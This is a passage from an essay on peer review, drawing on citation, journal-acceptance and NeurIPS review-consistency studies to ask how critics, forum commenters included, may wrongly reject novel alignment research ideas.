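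Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan found that counting citations over a short period can miss the value of novel research (NBER, *Bias against Novelty in Science*, 2016). Rejecting an unusual paper may therefore look correct after three years but mistaken after fifteen.

Even a complete citation count would measure only how much other researchers used or discussed a paper. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014) notes that highly technical papers tend to attract fewer citations even when their scientific value is greater. Researchers may also cite a paper because it states a problem well or because they want to refute it. ARC's report on ELK could become one of the most cited works in alignment even though ARC found a counterexample to every proposal in it.

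### New ideas in finished papers

Reviewers of finished papers seem more favourable to new ideas than reviewers of proposals. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) analysed 27,323 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and to 47 journals in the physical sciences. They counted a paper as novel if it cited journals that researchers seldom cite together.

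The journals accepted 32% of the manuscripts. The most novel fifth was accepted 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.6), after adjusting for factors such as the number of references and authors. Most of the preference came from editors. Across the journals with data on reviewers, recommendations were not strongly related to novelty. At *Cell*, editors accepted the most novel papers 18.1 points more often than the least novel, even when reviewers had been equally enthusiastic.

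Journals also favored familiar material. Papers whose references were mostly conventional had an acceptance rate 19.9 percentage points higher than the least conventional papers, though a mostly conventional paper can still cite a few unusual sources. *Cell* was an exception and tended to favor less conventional papers. Authors generally did best when they connected a new idea to work readers already knew. Someone with an original alignment proposal might get a fairer hearing by first explaining how it relates to debate or ELK.

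Teplitskiy and colleagues could measure novelty only for papers they could trace to a published version, so about half of the papers that *Cell* rejected are missing. If the missing papers were unusually novel, journals may favour novelty less than the researchers found, or not at all. They think serious distortion is unlikely, partly because novelty also predicted acceptance in a smaller set of *Cell* papers for which they had the original manuscripts. Their measure may also miss a new idea that draws on familiar journals.

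Still, Teplitskiy and colleagues found that reviewers disagreed no more about novel papers than about others, and they found no sign that reviewers rated novel work lower. These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that expert reviewers simply dislike new ideas.

### Before and after the results

Teplitskiy and colleagues think the model in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021) could explain why funders and journals treat novelty differently. In the model, scientists value research that changes what their colleagues believe. A finding can change beliefs a lot only if people doubted it beforehand. That doubt also makes reviewers expect a proposed project to fail, but once the work is done, the author can show reviewers the results.

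Reviewers can favor conventional ideas over unusual ones even if they are fair and like surprises. Suppose, as an invented example, that a conclusive test will show whether an idea works, and that reviewers value the test by how far it moves their estimate of the chance that the idea works. They give a conventional idea a 50% chance, so the test will move their estimate 50 points either way. They give an unusual idea a 10% chance, so their estimate will rise 90 points if the idea works and fall 10 points if it fails. They expect the test of the unusual idea to move their estimate by an average of 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 points, compared with 50 for the conventional idea, so they fund the conventional idea.

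The researcher who proposed the unusual idea has thought about it for longer than the reviewers and gives it a 60% chance. On that estimate the test is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10 = 58 points, more than the conventional idea. If the researcher can run the test without permission and it succeeds, the reviewers will value the unusual result more than the conventional one. But the researcher may be overconfident, in which case the reviewers were right to refuse.

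Early criticism on a forum comes at the proposal stage, before the author has results. Many alignment proposals never fully leave that stage because the systems they are meant for do not exist yet. Alignment researchers may therefore keep judging unusual ideas the way grant reviewers do, long after a biologist would have data to submit to a journal. Small experiments on existing models would help an unusual idea get past this stage if critics accepted them as evidence.

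### Two committees for the same paper

Reviewers also make errors that have nothing to do with novelty. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, gave 166 papers to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports the outcome:

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 22 |
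| First committee rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. Two committees that accepted the same numbers of papers at random would have disagreed on about 39%. Rejections were more consistent than acceptances. About 82% of the papers that one committee rejected were also rejected by the other, while only about half of the papers that one committee accepted were also accepted by the other.

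NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when many more people were submitting papers. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers, about a third less than chance would produce. The figure fell to 16.0% if near misses, such as a rejection that one committee thought could become an acceptance, counted as agreement. The growth in submissions had not made the decisions noticeably more or less consistent.

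The 2014 figures also show that fewer papers pass when critics work in series and each must approve. Each committee accepted about 26% of the papers. Only 13% would have passed if both committees had needed to approve, compared with 39% if one approval had been enough.

Disagreement shows that at least one committee was wrong about a paper but not which one. Suppose, for simplicity, that every paper is either good or bad and that the committees err independently. The 2014 results would then fit two very different stories:

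- About 52% of the papers were good. The committees never accepted a bad one, but each rejected about half of the good ones.
- About 10% of the papers were good. The committees accepted all of them, but each also accepted about 18% of the bad ones.

The numbers in the table fit both the first story, which has many false rejections, and the second, which has none. Alignment researchers could run the same kind of experiment by sending new proposals to two groups of critics. They would learn how much a verdict depends on who gives it, but not how many workable ideas both groups had rejected.

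### Judging an idea again after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, came closer to testing early judgements by having people carry out the ideas. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea about language models, written by either a human expert or an AI system. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Other experts scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with the ones reviewers had given the ideas beforehand.

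The AI system's ideas scored higher than the human experts' ideas when reviewers judged them as proposals. After the projects were carried out, the scores of the AI system's ideas fell significantly more on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. Their lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. Reviewers had overrated the AI system's proposals, which creates a risk of false acceptance more than of false rejection. They had also ranked the two groups wrongly, so a funder who relied on the early scores would have favoured the AI system's ideas without good reason.

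The later scores are still opinions, but the reviewers gave them after seeing experimental results. A similar experiment could measure false rejection in alignment research if it included ideas that critics had rejected. At 100 hours each, developing 40 rejected ideas would take one person about two years of full-time work. If 5% were workable, the researchers would expect to find only two, so they would need a larger sample for a good estimate. The method would also work only for ideas that researchers can test on existing models.

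### How forum critics differ from reviewers

Peer reviewers usually see an idea at a later stage than forum critics do. Even the six-page proposals at the medical school were prepared for evaluation, with a deadline and a prize, whereas a forum post may be only a few hours old. The medical school's evaluators disagreed this much about complete proposals, so people reading a sketch probably disagree even more, because each has to guess at the missing parts. But a forum critic can ask the author what a phrase means, which those evaluators could not do.

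Anonymity differs as well. The medical evaluators did not know whose proposal they were reading, and its authors never learned who had scored it. On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, everybody can see who wrote a post and who criticized it. A well-known author may get more patience than a newcomer with the same idea, as may have happened with applicants to the National Institutes of Health. Lane and colleagues suggest that reviewers worry about seeming too lenient, and critics may worry about this more when their colleagues can see their names.

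But public criticism is easier to correct, because an author can reply where every reader will see the response. One entrant in ARC's contest exposed a judging error this way. The evaluators in Lane's study could not find out that the low scores they were shown were invented.

The greatest difference is that journals and funders can block work, while people who comment on a forum post cannot. A journal can only keep a paper out of its own pages, and about 80% of the manuscripts that the three medical journals rejected appeared elsewhere. A funder can do more damage, because many projects cannot start without money. Someone who posts an idea on a forum can ignore an objection and carry on, as long as employers and funders do not treat the comments as a verdict. But a sketch is much easier to abandon than a paper that took a year to write, so a comment may end an idea that would have survived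 a formal rejection later.
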